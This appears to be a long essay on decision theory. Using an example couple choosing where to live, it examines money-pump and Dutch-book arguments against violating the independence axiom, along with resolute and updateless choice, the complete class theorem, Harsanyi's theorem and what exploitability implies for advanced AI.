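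Rabinowicz thinks resolute choice doesn't have to add an option. He writes that a resolute agent "is not a robot". It can deviate at every later choice, and it carries out its plan by deciding each time not to. This seems right, but it again raises the question of why Alice and Bob would decide on Atlanta when they could have Boston.

The couple might care about being steadfast, or about not being a trader's victim. Gustafsson says that any such concern is part of their overall preferences, to which the axioms apply. He also thinks it would be irrational to care about these things for their own sake. The couple have no reason to follow a plan just because they once adopted it, if their reasons for adopting it no longer apply, and a fee they could have avoided earlier is a sunk cost. In the last of his six accounts, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do something else. This can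 help an agent that has no preference between its options, but a couple who prefer Boston would choose Boston.

### Preferring whole policies all along

Kendiukhov replied to Thornley that neither half of the dilemma applies to the agent of ergodicity economics. He argued that the agent's preference was always about the whole course of its wealth, so it has the same preference at every step and never acts against it. Alice and Bob can give a similar reply, and their case is clearer because people dispute whether Kendiukhov's agent violates independence at all. If Alice and Bob are updateless, they score the Atlanta plan at 0.3024 and the Boston plan at 0.27 both before and after the news, so they prefer to go to Atlanta when the job falls through.

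But they also said that they would pick Boston if those were the only options. The scores below show what becomes of that preference when California was possible but didn't happen:

| Chance California had | Score of planning on Boston | Score of planning on Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1500 | 0.1200 |
| 10 percent | 0.1650 | 0.1596 |
| 80 percent | 0.2700 | 0.3024 |

The couple still prefer Boston to Atlanta if California was impossible or unlikely. If its chance was above 12.5 percent, they prefer Atlanta, even though the two options are the same. So the reply does not preserve a fixed preference for Boston over Atlanta.

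Whether this matters depends on what the couple meant. If they meant that they prefer moving to Boston for sure over moving to Atlanta for sure, they still have that preference. They also still violate independence, which concerns only how they rank lotteries before they learn anything. If they meant that they would choose Boston whenever only those two cities were left, they were wrong.

Gustafsson's dilemma depends on the second reading. For most of *Money-Pump Arguments*, he assumes that a choice should depend only on what is still possible, a principle he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*. An updateless couple rejects this principle. The couple who updated and paid the traders followed it and still violated independence, so Kendiukhov is too quick to equate rejecting the principle with rejecting independence. The updateless couple therefore needs a reason beyond rejecting independence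 to care about California after it has become impossible.

Garrabrant's reason for keeping the policy is fairness, since Bob has already had his chance of California and it is now Alice's turn. The mother in Machina's example has the same kind of reason for refusing to toss again for the treat. Gustafsson discusses her in a footnote and does not call her irrational. He says that giving a child the treat fairly and giving it unfairly are different outcomes, so her preference need not depend on what is no longer possible.

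If this is right, then going to Atlanta after Bob has had a good chance of California is also a different outcome from just going to Atlanta, and the couple may not have violated independence. The outcomes would then have to include the odds that Bob once had, which raises all the difficulties of redescribing outcomes. But the couple can refuse the trader under either description, and they have a better reason than merely having planned to. To show that they are irrational, a critic would have to argue that Bob's chance gives them no reason to favour Alice now that it has come to nothing. Gustafsson's dilemma doesn't show this, and his treatment of the mother suggests that he wouldn't want to claim it.

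### When there is nobody to be fair to

Such a reason is harder to find when only one person's money is at stake. For example, the best policy for the rank-dependent agent with Allais preferences keeps an 11 percent chance of €1 million after heads, although the agent would prefer the 10 percent chance of €5 million if it faced that choice in isolation.

Buchak defends agents of this kind in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), and appeals to resolute choice to protect them from exploitation. Gustafsson lists her among the philosophers whose resolute agents follow a plan even when they prefer not to. If he is right, his objection to acting against one's preferences applies directly to her view. Her agents could answer that they prefer the whole policy throughout, but then they would have to keep counting the tails world after the coin has landed heads. Elga and Gustafsson list her theory as compatible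 with requiring agents to ignore such worlds, so to give this answer she would have to reject that requirement.

Her agents would also need a reason to care about tails. A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* recommends her book for its analogy between gambling and population ethics. A gamble distributes benefits among a person's possible future selves, as a policy distributes them among different people, and in both cases one may prefer a more equal distribution to a larger total.

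This could explain why someone accepts a lower expected gain before the toss, but it is less convincing afterwards. When the job falls through, Alice and Bob both still exist, and each can complain if the couple's choice is unfair. The self who would have existed if the coin had landed tails does not exist, so keeping the 11 percent chance does nothing for him. An agent with Allais preferences can make itself as safe from traders as Alice and Bob are, but it has a weaker justification for doing so.

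### Leaving money on the table

One commenter on Kendiukhov's post argued that an agent that ignores its preferences among the remaining options takes something it likes less than another option it could have had. Falling for a money pump is bad for the same reason, so the commenter found it strange to insist that agents avoid pumps while allowing this loss.

A couple that updates would count this as a real loss. When the job falls through, they would pay up to about 0.039 each to go to Boston, while the updateless couple refuse to go even for free. But the updateless couple aren't refusing anything they both want, because moving from Atlanta to Boston takes 0.3 from Alice and gives 0.3 to Bob. The fee for making the Atlanta plan final, by contrast, leaves both Alice and Bob worse off in every world.

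The updateless couple would take anything that both partners wanted. If the trader offered them free furniture in Atlanta, and accepting it changed nothing in California, they would accept, because a policy that included the furniture would score higher than the same policy without it. The Allais agent also refuses only a mixed offer, since swapping after heads would give it a larger prize but a smaller chance of winning anything. The commenter is right that these agents pass up options that an updating agent would prefer. But calling this a loss assumes that the updating agent's ranking is correct, which is the point in dispute.

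### Whether the defence excuses circular preferences

If Alice and Bob can defend themselves by keeping to a policy, perhaps the academic with circular preferences can too. He prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, but he can resolve to keep A and refuse all the dean's offers. Someone who thinks circular preferences are plainly irrational will conclude that the defence proves too much.

The academic's position is weaker, though, because he has no score for identifying the best policy, as Alice and Bob do. Rabinowicz distinguishes benign cycles of preference, where the agent can still say which options are worth choosing from the whole set, from vicious ones, where it can't. If the academic's cycle is benign, he can pick A, B or C and keep to his choice, with no reason to pick A minus $20 when A is available. If it is vicious, no policy is worth choosing, and being resolute doesn't help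 him.

The academic also has less reason to keep to his plan than Alice and Bob do. Gustafsson uses circular preferences as his example when he argues against caring about past plans. At the last offer, the academic prefers C to A, and he already preferred C to A when he resolved to keep A. So even when he was making the plan, he would have preferred to take C at the end. When Alice and Bob made their plan, by contrast, they wanted to go to Atlanta if the job fell through, for a reason that did not depend on the plan. The academic also learns nothing between the dean's offers that could explain why he refuses C now but would take it on another occasion. Independence therefore does differ from transitivity here, but the difference lies in the agents' reasons, since the academic can be just as resolute as the couple.

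Rabinowicz would be less troubled than most if the defence did excuse circular preferences, because he thinks they can have good grounds. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher George Schumm, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. She can't distinguish very similar shades. Between boxes 1 and 2, she can see a difference only in the blue balls, and she likes the one in box 2 better. Between boxes 2 and 3, she can see a difference only in the green balls, and likes the one in box 3 better. Between boxes 3 and 1, she can see a difference only in the red balls, and likes the one in box 1 better. If she always prefers the box with the ball she likes better, her preferences form a circle.

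### Whether the agent can keep to its plan

An agent who foresees his later choices but cannot hold himself to a plan can still lose money. Suppose the dean charges $20 for each swap, makes three offers in all, and repeats any offer the academic refuses. Rabinowicz designed this kind of persistent exploiter to catch sophisticated choosers. Assume that the fees are too small to change the academic's preferences. He knows that he will accept the last offer, whatever it is, and by working backwards he finds that he will accept the second one too. If he refuses the first, he will therefore make two swaps and end up with B less $40. If he accepts it, he will make three swaps and end up $60 poorer with A, the contract he started with. He prefers that outcome, so he accepts.

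McClennen takes this sort of weakness as an argument for being resolute. Rabinowicz agrees that resoluteness is worth having but doesn't think rationality requires it. He regards it as a form of self-control that varies between people, can improve with training, and is usually weaker over longer periods. In his view, whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when making it, and how well the agent will keep to its plans is just one of the facts it has to consider.

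He therefore proposes a compromise he calls *wise choice*. The agent chooses the best of the plans that it expects to carry out if it adopts them. Alice and Bob can keep the Atlanta plan without paying for protection if they are sure they would refuse Boston, but they should pay if they are sure they would give in.

They may also be unsure. Suppose they think they would stick to Atlanta with probability q and otherwise swap to Boston for free. Going without protection then scores

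(0.30 + 0.06q)(0.90 − 0.06q).

If the couple each pay 0.002 to make the plan final, they score 0.3000, so going without protection is better only if q is above about 0.92. A couple who are 90 percent sure of themselves should therefore pay the trader. This is a reasonable decision given their degree of self-control, even though a more resolute couple would keep the money.

In laboratory experiments, many people seem to keep to their plans. Hey and Panaccione (2011), in *Dynamic decision making*, asked people to make two decisions about allocating a sum of money, with a random event in between. They classified most of them as resolute, a smaller but significant number as sophisticated, and few as naive or myopic. Hey and Lotito (2009), in *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?*, observed how people evaluated decision problems as well as what they chose, and found slightly more naive choosers than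 resolute ones and very few sophisticated ones. The difference suggests that the proportions depend on the task or on the method of classification. Neither study shows whether the resolute choosers were rational to stick to their plans, and choices alone can't reveal whether someone overrode a preference, changed it, or preferred the whole policy from the start.

### From being exploitable to being irrational

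Suppose Alice and Bob update, can't keep to their plan, and pay the trader. To conclude that their preferences are irrational, one needs some further principles, which Gustafsson states explicitly. One is that a rational agent is never exploited by a money pump. Another is that if a series of choices violates a requirement of rationality, then either one of the choices was irrational or something was already wrong with the agent's beliefs or preferences. A third is that preferences that would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation.

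Rabinowicz denies that a loss spread over several choices must involve irrationality. He imagines a husband and wife who own everything jointly but can each trade without the other's consent. The wife ranks Y first, X second and Z last, while the husband prefers Z to Y. A trader can get the wife to swap X for Y, then the husband to swap Y for Z, then the wife to swap Z for X, and collect a fee each time. The couple end up with what they started with, less three fees, although neither has circular preferences and each made only trades they wanted. It would be good for them to coordinate better, but Rabinowicz doesn't think either is irrational. He thinks one person at different times can be like this household.

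The comparison fits a couple that updates, because the trader profits from a disagreement between the couple before the news and the couple after it. But the husband and wife disagree because they are two people with different tastes, whereas Alice and Bob have the same tastes and use the same rule on both days. They disagree with their earlier selves because of how they apply the rule. Gustafsson makes a similar point when he considers the objection that an agent can't be blamed for missing a plan it was unable to secure. He says he is criticizing the structure of the agent's preferences, which prevents it from securing the plan, rather than its first choice, which may well be rational given those preferences.

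Rabinowicz has another example in which the exploited person is harder to fault. A man expects that brainwashing may soon make him too sceptical of some claim. He now thinks that if he later gives the claim a probability of 1/2, its probability will really be 3/4. A bookmaker sells him a bet for 15 that pays 20 if the claim is true, and will refund the 15 if the man's later probability is not 1/2. The man also pays 1 for a bet that returns 5 if his later probability is 1/2, which he thinks has a one-in-five chance of happening. If it happens, he gains 4 on the second bet but will then sell the first one back for 10, losing 5, so he is down by 1 overall. If it doesn't happen, he gets his refund but loses the 1 he paid for the second bet.

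Foresight doesn't protect him if the bookmaker adds a small bonus to each bet and will make the later offer whether or not he accepts the earlier ones. He knows that he will accept the later offer, so refusing the earlier bets would only lose him their bonuses. He is exploitable because he rightly distrusts his later judgment, so a person can be exploitable without having unreasonable beliefs now. His case doesn't show that Alice and Bob's preferences are reasonable, because they don't expect their judgment to get worse. Rabinowicz admits that the same difference weakens his comparison with circular preferences.

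Elga and Gustafsson accept that a money pump needs support from two further arguments, and for both they refer to the philosopher Alan Hájek's work on Dutch books. The first would have to show that agents with suitable other preferences are safe from exploitation, since a weakness that every agent shared would not count against any particular preferences. The second would have to answer the objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

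Another objection, from a reader of *On The Independence Axiom*, is that even if a money pump limits what an agent should do in some sequences of choices, it doesn't show what the agent should choose elsewhere. Alice and Bob, for example, may never meet a trader who knows their preferences. But if they update and can't trust themselves to stick with Atlanta, they would pay Bob's prospective employer to delay its answer even if the employer didn't want to exploit them.

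## Whether an unexploited policy is expected utility with other weights

Alice and Bob violate independence, but the traders' schemes fail once the couple choose a whole policy and keep to it. A theorem from statistics shows that if an agent can randomise between its policies, then under fairly mild conditions every policy that isn't dominated also maximises some weighted sum of utilities. This makes the couple's approach look less like an alternative to expected utility theory, because an observer who saw only their policy could conclude that they were maximising expected utility with weights they had never mentioned.

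### The complete class theorem

Statisticians call this result the complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. In the 2018 essay *Complete Class*, Demski recommends it over money pumps as a foundation for expected utility theory. A money pump shows what a hypothetical trader could do to an agent, and Demski sees no purely practical reason to change one's decisions because of a thought experiment. With the theorem, one can instead help the agent by pointing to a policy that is better for it whichever world is real.

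Suppose there are two possible worlds and three actions. A safe action yields 2 in both worlds. One risky action yields 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and the other yields the reverse. No action dominates another, yet no probabilities make the safe action best, because one of the risky actions always has an expected utility of at least 5.5. But if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the risky actions, it expects 5.5 in each world, so the coin toss dominates the safe action.

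To see why this works in general, draw each policy as a point on a graph, with its expected utility in the first world on the horizontal axis and in the second world on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies gives the points on the straight line between them, so the attainable points form a solid shape with no dents. Now pick an undominated policy. No attainable point lies above it and to its right. One can therefore draw a straight line through it that touches the edge of the attainable set and has the whole set on one side. The line has an equation of the form

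w₁x + w₂y = constant,

and no attainable point gives a higher total than the points on the line. The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the *supporting weights*. In the example, the edge runs straight from (1, 10) to (10, 1), so the weights are equal. At a corner of the set, many lines fit, and so do many pairs of weights. With more than two worlds, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

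Demski's version assumes finitely many worlds and actions. A policy is then undominated exactly when it maximises a weighted sum whose weights are all positive. He warns that without this assumption, the mathematics gets much harder and the case for expected utility gets weaker.

The theorem also assumes that the agent values a mixture, within each world, by its expected utility there. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post from 2026, objects that the theorem assumes from the start that agents have a utility function. The assumption about mixtures matters for some rules that violate independence. Suppose the safe action yielded 4 instead of 2. The coin toss would still dominate it in the theorem's sense, by 5.5 to 4. But a rank-dependent agent that squares its probabilities scores a toss between 10 and 1 at 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25, so it would prefer the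 sure 4. This preference isn't obviously a mistake, because the toss would leave the agent with 1 half the time.

Demski sketches a way to avoid the assumption by counting the result of the coin toss as part of the world. He thinks any violation of independence would then allow an improvement that makes no world worse. That doesn't seem to apply to the rank-dependent agent, since the sure 4 beats the toss in half of the enlarged set of worlds. The assumption is harmless for Alice and Bob, because each judges lotteries by expected utility and only the way they combine their verdicts is non-linear.

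### Weights on worlds and weights on people

When the axes of the graph stand for possible worlds, the supporting weights act as probabilities, but they need not be the agent's beliefs. Suppose the rank-dependent agent knows that a fair coin decides between two worlds, and it can have either a utility of 9 in the first and 1 in the second, or 4 in both. It scores the uneven policy at 3, so it takes the even one. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would do that only if it gave the first world a probability of at most 3/8. If the uneven policy instead yields 1 in the first world and 9 in the second, the rank-dependent agent still takes the even one, but the expected utility maximiser would need to give the first world a probability of at least 5/8, so no single belief about the coin fits both choices.

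Demski points out that the proof also works if the axes stand for people instead of worlds, with each point showing how well a policy does by each person's utility function. The supporting weights are then shares of influence. He calls this an "amusing mathematical pun" and cautions that the two kinds of weight may have nothing in common beyond the mathematics. Evidence can't show that a person's share of influence is wrong, as it can for a probability.

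Both kinds appear in *Geometric UDT*, where the parties to the bargain are hypotheses about what people value. In the version of the puppies-and-rainbows problem where swapping brought gains of 20 and 10, the machine chose to swap. Swapping has the highest expected value only if the probability that people love rainbows is between about 39 and 45 percent, but the machine's actual estimate is 50 percent. Demski's "fair prior" is a number in that range. It looks like a belief but comes from the terms of the bargain, so the machine shouldn't use it as its odds when betting on whether people love rainbows.

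When a group's members disagree about the facts, the group sometimes also has to change their shares after an observation. Demski explains that a result of Andrew Critch's implies that an undominated policy gives more influence to those whose predictions come true. Suppose Alice and Bob start with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, but Alice thinks the chance of no job offer is 30 percent and Bob thinks it is 10 percent. If no offer comes, multiplying each share by the probability its owner gave to that event gives 0.21 for Alice and 0.03 for Bob, so Alice now has seven-eighths of the influence. In Garrabrant's story the couple agree about the odds, so news alone doesn't change their shares.

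### The weights for Alice and Bob

The couple's best plan, with an 80 percent chance of California, gives Alice an expected utility of 0.36 and Bob 0.84. A small change that adds a to Alice's figure and b to Bob's changes the logarithm of their score by about

a/0.36 + b/0.84.

No available change makes this positive, or they would have chosen it. They can mix a little of any other policy into their own, so this holds for a change towards any other policy. Their plan therefore maximises a weighted sum in which each partner's weight is proportional to one over that partner's expected utility. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob. If their exponents in Garrabrant's formula were unequal, each partner's weight would be proportional to that partner's exponent divided by their expected utility.

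With these weights, California is worth 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51, Atlanta 0.48 and Boston 0.36. An expected utility maximiser with this utility function would take the job if Bob got it and otherwise go to Atlanta, as the couple do. Because the plan is at a corner of the attainable set, any weight on Alice between 0.5 and about 0.73 supports it.

Now suppose that Atlanta and Boston are the only options. Alice and Bob prefer Boston if they have to pick one city, but they would rather hold a lottery with a one-in-three chance of Atlanta. The lottery gives each of them an expected utility of 0.4, so it scores 0.16, compared with 0.15 for Boston. Because their expected utilities are equal, the weights that support the lottery are equal too, and no other weights support it. Under equal weights, Atlanta and Boston are both worth 0.4.

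The formula for the weights, one over each partner's expected utility, depends on the couple being able to use lotteries. Without lotteries, they would choose Boston, and the formula would give Alice a weight of 0.625 and her partner 0.375. With those weights, Atlanta scores higher than Boston, 0.45 to 0.375. Any weights that gave Alice less than half would support Boston, but the formula wouldn't produce them.

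With lotteries available, the weights depend on the chance of California as follows:

| Chance of California | If there is no offer | Alice | Bob | Supporting weights (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lottery, 33% Atlanta | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 20 percent | Lottery, 62.5% Atlanta | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 50 percent | Atlanta | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.57, 0.43 |
| 80 percent | Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.70, 0.30 |

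The couple's choice in each row of the table is consistent with a weighted sum, but no fixed pair of weights produces all the choices. This is because the lotteries require exactly equal weights, which would leave the couple indifferent among them. A trader can exploit the change of weights only if the couple plan for several problems separately.

### Whether the couple have become expected utility maximisers

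Readers argued about this in the comments under *Why Not Subagents?*, a post about agents with incomplete preferences. One thought that an agent that keeps counting lost possibilities ends up behaving much as expected utility theory recommends. He asked for an example of an agent that would fall to a money pump if it followed its preferences naively, but that escapes by being updateless and can't be described as having changed its preferences. Another reader conceded that an agent that has settled on a plan looks like an expected utility maximiser, but offered Garrabrant's couple as an example of what the first reader had asked for. This second reader suspected that independence is special among the axioms, because the trader exploits the agent's response to new information.

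A third reader objected that an agent with circular preferences doesn't become an expected utility maximiser by being resolute. At one point in a plan it reliably picks B over a slightly worse version of A, but if it meets the same two options from scratch, it picks the worsened A. No utility function can rank each above the other. The second reader answered that he had meant only that an expected utility maximiser with the same picture of the world could have produced any *single* sequence of the agent's actions.

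On the weaker meaning, Alice and Bob qualify. Suppose they hand the decision to a relocation agent and tell him to maximise 0.7 times Alice's utility plus 0.3 times Bob's. If the job falls through, the relocation agent compares 0.48 with 0.36, sends them to Atlanta and refuses to pay for Boston. He doesn't need to remember that California was ever possible. A critic of resolute choice could say that the couple have escaped the trader by adopting the relocation agent's preferences, and that these satisfy independence.

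But the instructions stop working when the problem changes. If Atlanta and Boston had always been the only options, the relocation agent would send the couple to Atlanta, although they wanted a lottery or, failing that, Boston. The agent and the couple can disagree even after a smaller change. Suppose the couple know from the start that someone will pay both of them to choose Boston if the job falls through. The agent accepts any payment above 0.12 each. If the couple have to decide outright whether to accept, they require about 0.13 each, because the payment changes their expected utilities and therefore the weights.

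They also couldn't have written the instructions without first solving the problem, because the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 come from the expected utilities of 0.36 and 0.84, which result from the plan they had already chosen. In the two-city problem, equal weights don't identify the choice, because every lottery between the cities gets the same total. *unpacking geometric rationality* notes that an agent following Garrabrant's rule has to keep track of which mixed strategy it is carrying out, or it may toss again, as the son in Machina's example asked his mother to do. Someone maximising the equally weighted sum doesn't need to keep track of this, because another lottery would make no difference to them.

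The redescription also works in reverse. Suppose a couple maximise a weighted sum, with 40 percent of the weight on Alice, and therefore choose Boston over Atlanta. Their choice also maximises a product with exponents of about 0.29 and 0.71, where each exponent is proportional to the partner's weight times the partner's expected utility. If fitting one problem were enough to show which rule an agent follows, this couple would be following Garrabrant's rule, even though they are maximising a sum.

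So the committed couple maximise expected utility in each problem taken alone, but their preferences as a whole do not fit expected utility, and independence is a condition on the whole. To judge a given agent, one can ask whether anybody could write down its weights before seeing its options. This is possible for an expected utility maximiser, but for Alice and Bob one could write down only the rule that produces the weights.

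### Harsanyi's theorem and side payments

The economist John Harsanyi gave an older argument that a group should have fixed weights. He proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and each of its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* lists this as one of three arguments he gave for adding up people's welfare.

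Demski derives a result similar to Harsanyi's from the complete class theorem by replacing worlds with people. Harsanyi assumes that the group satisfies independence, so it has the same weights in every problem. Demski assumes only that the group avoids dominated policies in the problem it faces, which allows it to use other weights in the next one. Alice and Bob can therefore accept Demski's conclusion while rejecting independence. Neither result determines which weights a group should use. Demski thinks that making them equal requires further reasons, as choosing a sensible prior does.

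*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about what goals to give an AI, takes a firmer line. It argues that if its axioms conflict with the intuition that there should be an extra term for equality, one should give up the intuition, because the axioms are rudimentary and the intuition is untrustworthy. But the independence axiom looks less rudimentary in a case like the couple's. Someone who finds it clear that it is Alice's turn after Bob had a good chance of California has some reason to doubt the axiom, and Harsanyi's proof can't remove that doubt because it assumes the axiom.

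A critic of Garrabrant's example objects that Alice and Bob have overlooked a contract that would leave both better off than the Atlanta plan. Under this contract, they would move to Boston if the job fell through, and Bob would more than compensate Alice.

Whether he is right depends on how much Bob loses from a payment and how much Alice gains. Suppose everything Bob gives up is worth 1.2 times as much to her. If they go to Boston and he gives up 0.27, he keeps 0.23 and she has 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.27 = 0.624. Both do better than in Atlanta, where he would have had 0.2 and she would have had 0.6. The contract changes nothing in California, so it dominates the Atlanta plan, and Garrabrant's rule would reject that plan too.

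Garrabrant agrees that if the couple could transfer utility freely at a given exchange rate, they should maximise the sum at that rate and then make a side payment. On the graph, unlimited transfers at a constant rate turn the edge of the attainable set into a straight line with the same slope in every problem, so the supporting weights never change. At a rate of 1.2, the couple would count each unit of Bob's utility as 1.2 of Alice's. Boston would be worth 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 and Atlanta 0.84, whatever chance California had. The product would determine only how much Bob pays.

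His defence is that he assumes efficient compensation is impossible, and he chose a large decision, where to live for the rest of their lives, to make this plausible. With the numbers used here, Alice needs 0.3 to be as well off in Boston as in Atlanta, and Bob gains exactly 0.3 by moving there. So if what Bob gives up is worth any less to Alice than to him, he would have to give up more than he gains to compensate her.

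The assumption is reasonable for many couples. If they already share their savings, Bob can't pay Alice with money that is half hers, and he may have nothing else she wants as much as living in Atlanta. The assumption is much less reasonable for two companies dividing the profits of a joint venture, since they can settle almost everything in cash. So before concluding that a group needs a non-linear rule, one should check what its members can pay each other. The more they can settle by payments at a steady rate, the less their weights can vary.

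### From avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility

People have also argued that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, because a capable system won't let others exploit it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this argument for systems at least roughly as capable as people across cognitive tasks. He rejects its three premises: that a money pump exists for violations of each axiom, that such systems will avoid being exploited, and that knowing they maximise expected utility would help us predict what they do.

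Bales disputes the claim about money pumps because nobody has found one that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. He accepts that a pump exists for independence, but says in a footnote that the argument may fail under a rival decision theory of the kind Garrabrant favours. The updateless Alice and Bob show how it could fail. To infer that an unexploited agent satisfies independence, one would first have to show that the agent updates.

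Bales also doubts that competent agents will be immune to exploitation. Company boards operate under fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can make their collective preferences circular. An exploitable weakness in an agent's preferences harms it only if somebody knows about the weakness, wants to use it and has the means. Removing every such weakness wouldn't protect the agent from fraud, threats or a better-informed trader, all of which also work on expected utility maximisers.

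Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. Satisfying the axioms exactly can take an impossible amount of computation if an agent describes the world in fine detail, and effort spent on consistency can't go to other things, such as learning how the stock market works. An AI with circular preferences might even have a reason not to build a consistent successor. If the AI prefers C to A, and the successor would pay to get A instead of C, then the AI would see the successor as paying to make things worse. He concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably move AI systems closer to expected utility in the situations they meet most often, but won't make them follow it completely.

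Bales's objection to the last premise applies most directly to supporting weights. Like Schwarz, he thinks that any behaviour, even paying to go round in a circle, maximises expected utility for some choice of utilities. We therefore can't infer anything about what an agent will do just from learning that it maximises expected utility. Bales thinks the model is useful only when we have independent reasons to expect some utility functions and not others.

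Supporting weights aren't quite as empty, because the partners' utilities are fixed and only the weights are free. Suppose we know only that Alice and Bob maximise *some* weighted sum of their utilities, with positive weights that may differ from one problem to the next. By the complete class theorem, this is equivalent to saying that they never choose a dominated policy. We can then predict that they won't pay the traders for protection, but not whether they will live in Atlanta or Boston. To predict that, we need to know either that their weights are fixed and what they are, or how the weights depend on the options. In their case, it would be enough to know that they multiply their utilities.

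## Testing for a Dutch book: bets priced singly and together

The traders who took money from Alice and Bob relied on news about Bob's job. A bookmaker can work faster by offering several bets at once, hoping the agent will accept a combination that loses in every possible world. Whether the agent avoids this loss depends much more on what it takes into account when it prices a bet than on whether its rule satisfies independence.

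### The argument from Ramsey and de Finetti

The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. They used it to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes a version based on de Finetti's work as a game. The agent prices a ticket on each of several possibilities, exactly one of which will come true. Each ticket pays $1 if its possibility comes true. An opponent then decides how many of each ticket to buy from or sell to the agent. The opponent can guarantee a profit exactly when the prices break the laws of probability, as they do when rain and no rain are both priced at 60 cents.

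The same method works on prices that don't add up properly. Suppose P and Q can't both be true, and the agent prices a ticket on P at 20 cents, one on Q at 30 cents and one on "P or Q" at 60 cents. The opponent sells the agent the third ticket and buys the other two from it, which costs the agent 10 cents. The payouts then cancel out, because the agent collects $1 on "P or Q" exactly when it owes $1 on P or on Q.

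*On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew 2018) separates the Dutch book argument into three premises. One is the mathematical theorem. Another is that beliefs are irrational if they require a series of choices that is certain to leave a person worse off than some other series would. The third is that a person's beliefs determine how much they should pay for a bet, so someone who is 60 percent sure of rain should pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Pettigrew says the third premise assumes that the person is neutral about risk and values every dollar equally, and that neither assumption is realistic.

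The philosopher Brian Hedden disputes the link between beliefs and prices even for such a person. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that a claim is true and also 99 percent sure that it is false. If beliefs fix prices, they should pay up to £99 for a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true, and the same for a ticket that pays £100 if it is false. But if they weigh each possible gain and loss by how strongly they believe it will happen, they will pay at most £50 for either ticket. The pair then costs at most £100 and pays £100, so a bookmaker can't make money from it, even though the person's beliefs are still absurd.

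The argument also needs a way to get from single bets to combinations, which the package principle provides. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states the principle this way: someone who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. According to Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993), Henry Kyburg objected to this assumption in 1978, and the objection is prominent in Frederic Schick's 1986 article "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps".

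Hájek gives two reasons why the principle can fail. One is that prizes can affect each other's value. If neither of two prizes would cover your bus fare but both together would, each ticket is worth little alone and the pair is worth a lot. The other is that placing one bet can change the probability of winning another. A man may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but if she hates him betting on politics, a bet on Labour will ruin her mood and lose him the second bet. One can't simply exclude such cases, because a person's only violations of the probability laws might occur in them.

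### Two tickets that insure each other

An agent has 100 in cash and two tickets. One ticket pays 100 in the first of two equally likely worlds and the other pays 100 in the second, so the agent will have 200 in either world. It ranks its holdings by the geometric mean of its wealth across the two worlds.

Suppose the agent prices each ticket as though it were the only one. With 100 in cash and one ticket, its wealth would be 200 or 100, which scores √(200 × 100) = 141.42. It is therefore willing to sell each ticket for 41.42, and would strictly prefer to sell for a penny more. The bookmaker pays 82.84 for both tickets and is certain to collect 100, while the agent ends up with 182.84 in both worlds.

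Now suppose it counts everything it holds. Selling the first ticket for x leaves it with 100 + x in one world and 200 + x in the other, so its lowest acceptable price satisfies

√((100 + x)(200 + x)) = 200,

which gives x = 56.16. It then has 156.16 in cash and one ticket. Since this also scores 200, it will sell the second ticket for 43.84. The two prices add up to exactly 100. The first ticket costs more because selling it exposes the agent to risk, while selling the second removes the risk again.

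The result is similar for an agent that values money linearly but thinks the chance of the first world could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. It scores its holdings by their lowest expected value in that range. A single ticket scores 30, so if the agent prices the tickets separately, it sells each for 30. If it prices them together, the pair scores 100 and selling one would leave a ticket that scores 30, so it asks 70 for the first. It then sells the second for 30.

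| Pricing | Geometric mean | Worst case over the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each ticket as if it were the only one | 41.42 + 41.42 = 82.84 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| Counting everything, one after the other | 56.16 + 43.84 = 100 | 70 + 30 = 100 |

The geometric agent satisfies independence, because it maximises expected utility with a logarithmic utility for wealth. The worst-case agent violates it. It scores either ticket alone at 30, but scores a fair coin toss between them at 50, because the toss gives an even chance of 100 in each world. Yet both agents lose money if they price the tickets separately, but not if they price them together.

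Ramsey thought the real fault in someone open to a Dutch book was that their choices would depend on how the options were presented. An agent that uses the geometric mean and prices tickets separately has this fault, because it refuses 90 for the pair but accepts 45 for each. An agent that counts everything it owns refuses both offers, since selling one ticket for 45 scores 188.5 and selling both scores 190, while keeping both scores 200. This agent rejects the package principle, but its answer doesn't depend on how the exchange is presented.

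A defender of the package principle could ask for bets that pay in utility instead of money. This works for the geometric agent, because the values of its tickets add up if each ticket adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of its wealth. It doesn't help with the worst-case agent, whose utility is already linear in money. That agent's tickets score 30 each and 100 together because of the way it combines worlds, so an argument that assumes the principle already assumes that this way of combining them is wrong. Hájek adds that the usual way of defining utilities starts from preferences that fit expected utility theory, which may make the bets unnecessary.

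In *Nonlinear desirability theory*, Miranda and Zaffalon (2022) drop the assumption of a linear scale from a theory about which gambles an agent accepts. They use a more general operation to determine which further gambles the agent is committed to accepting. Payoffs are in ordinary money, and the theory can accommodate the Allais choices.

### Ignoring a holding and ignoring another offer

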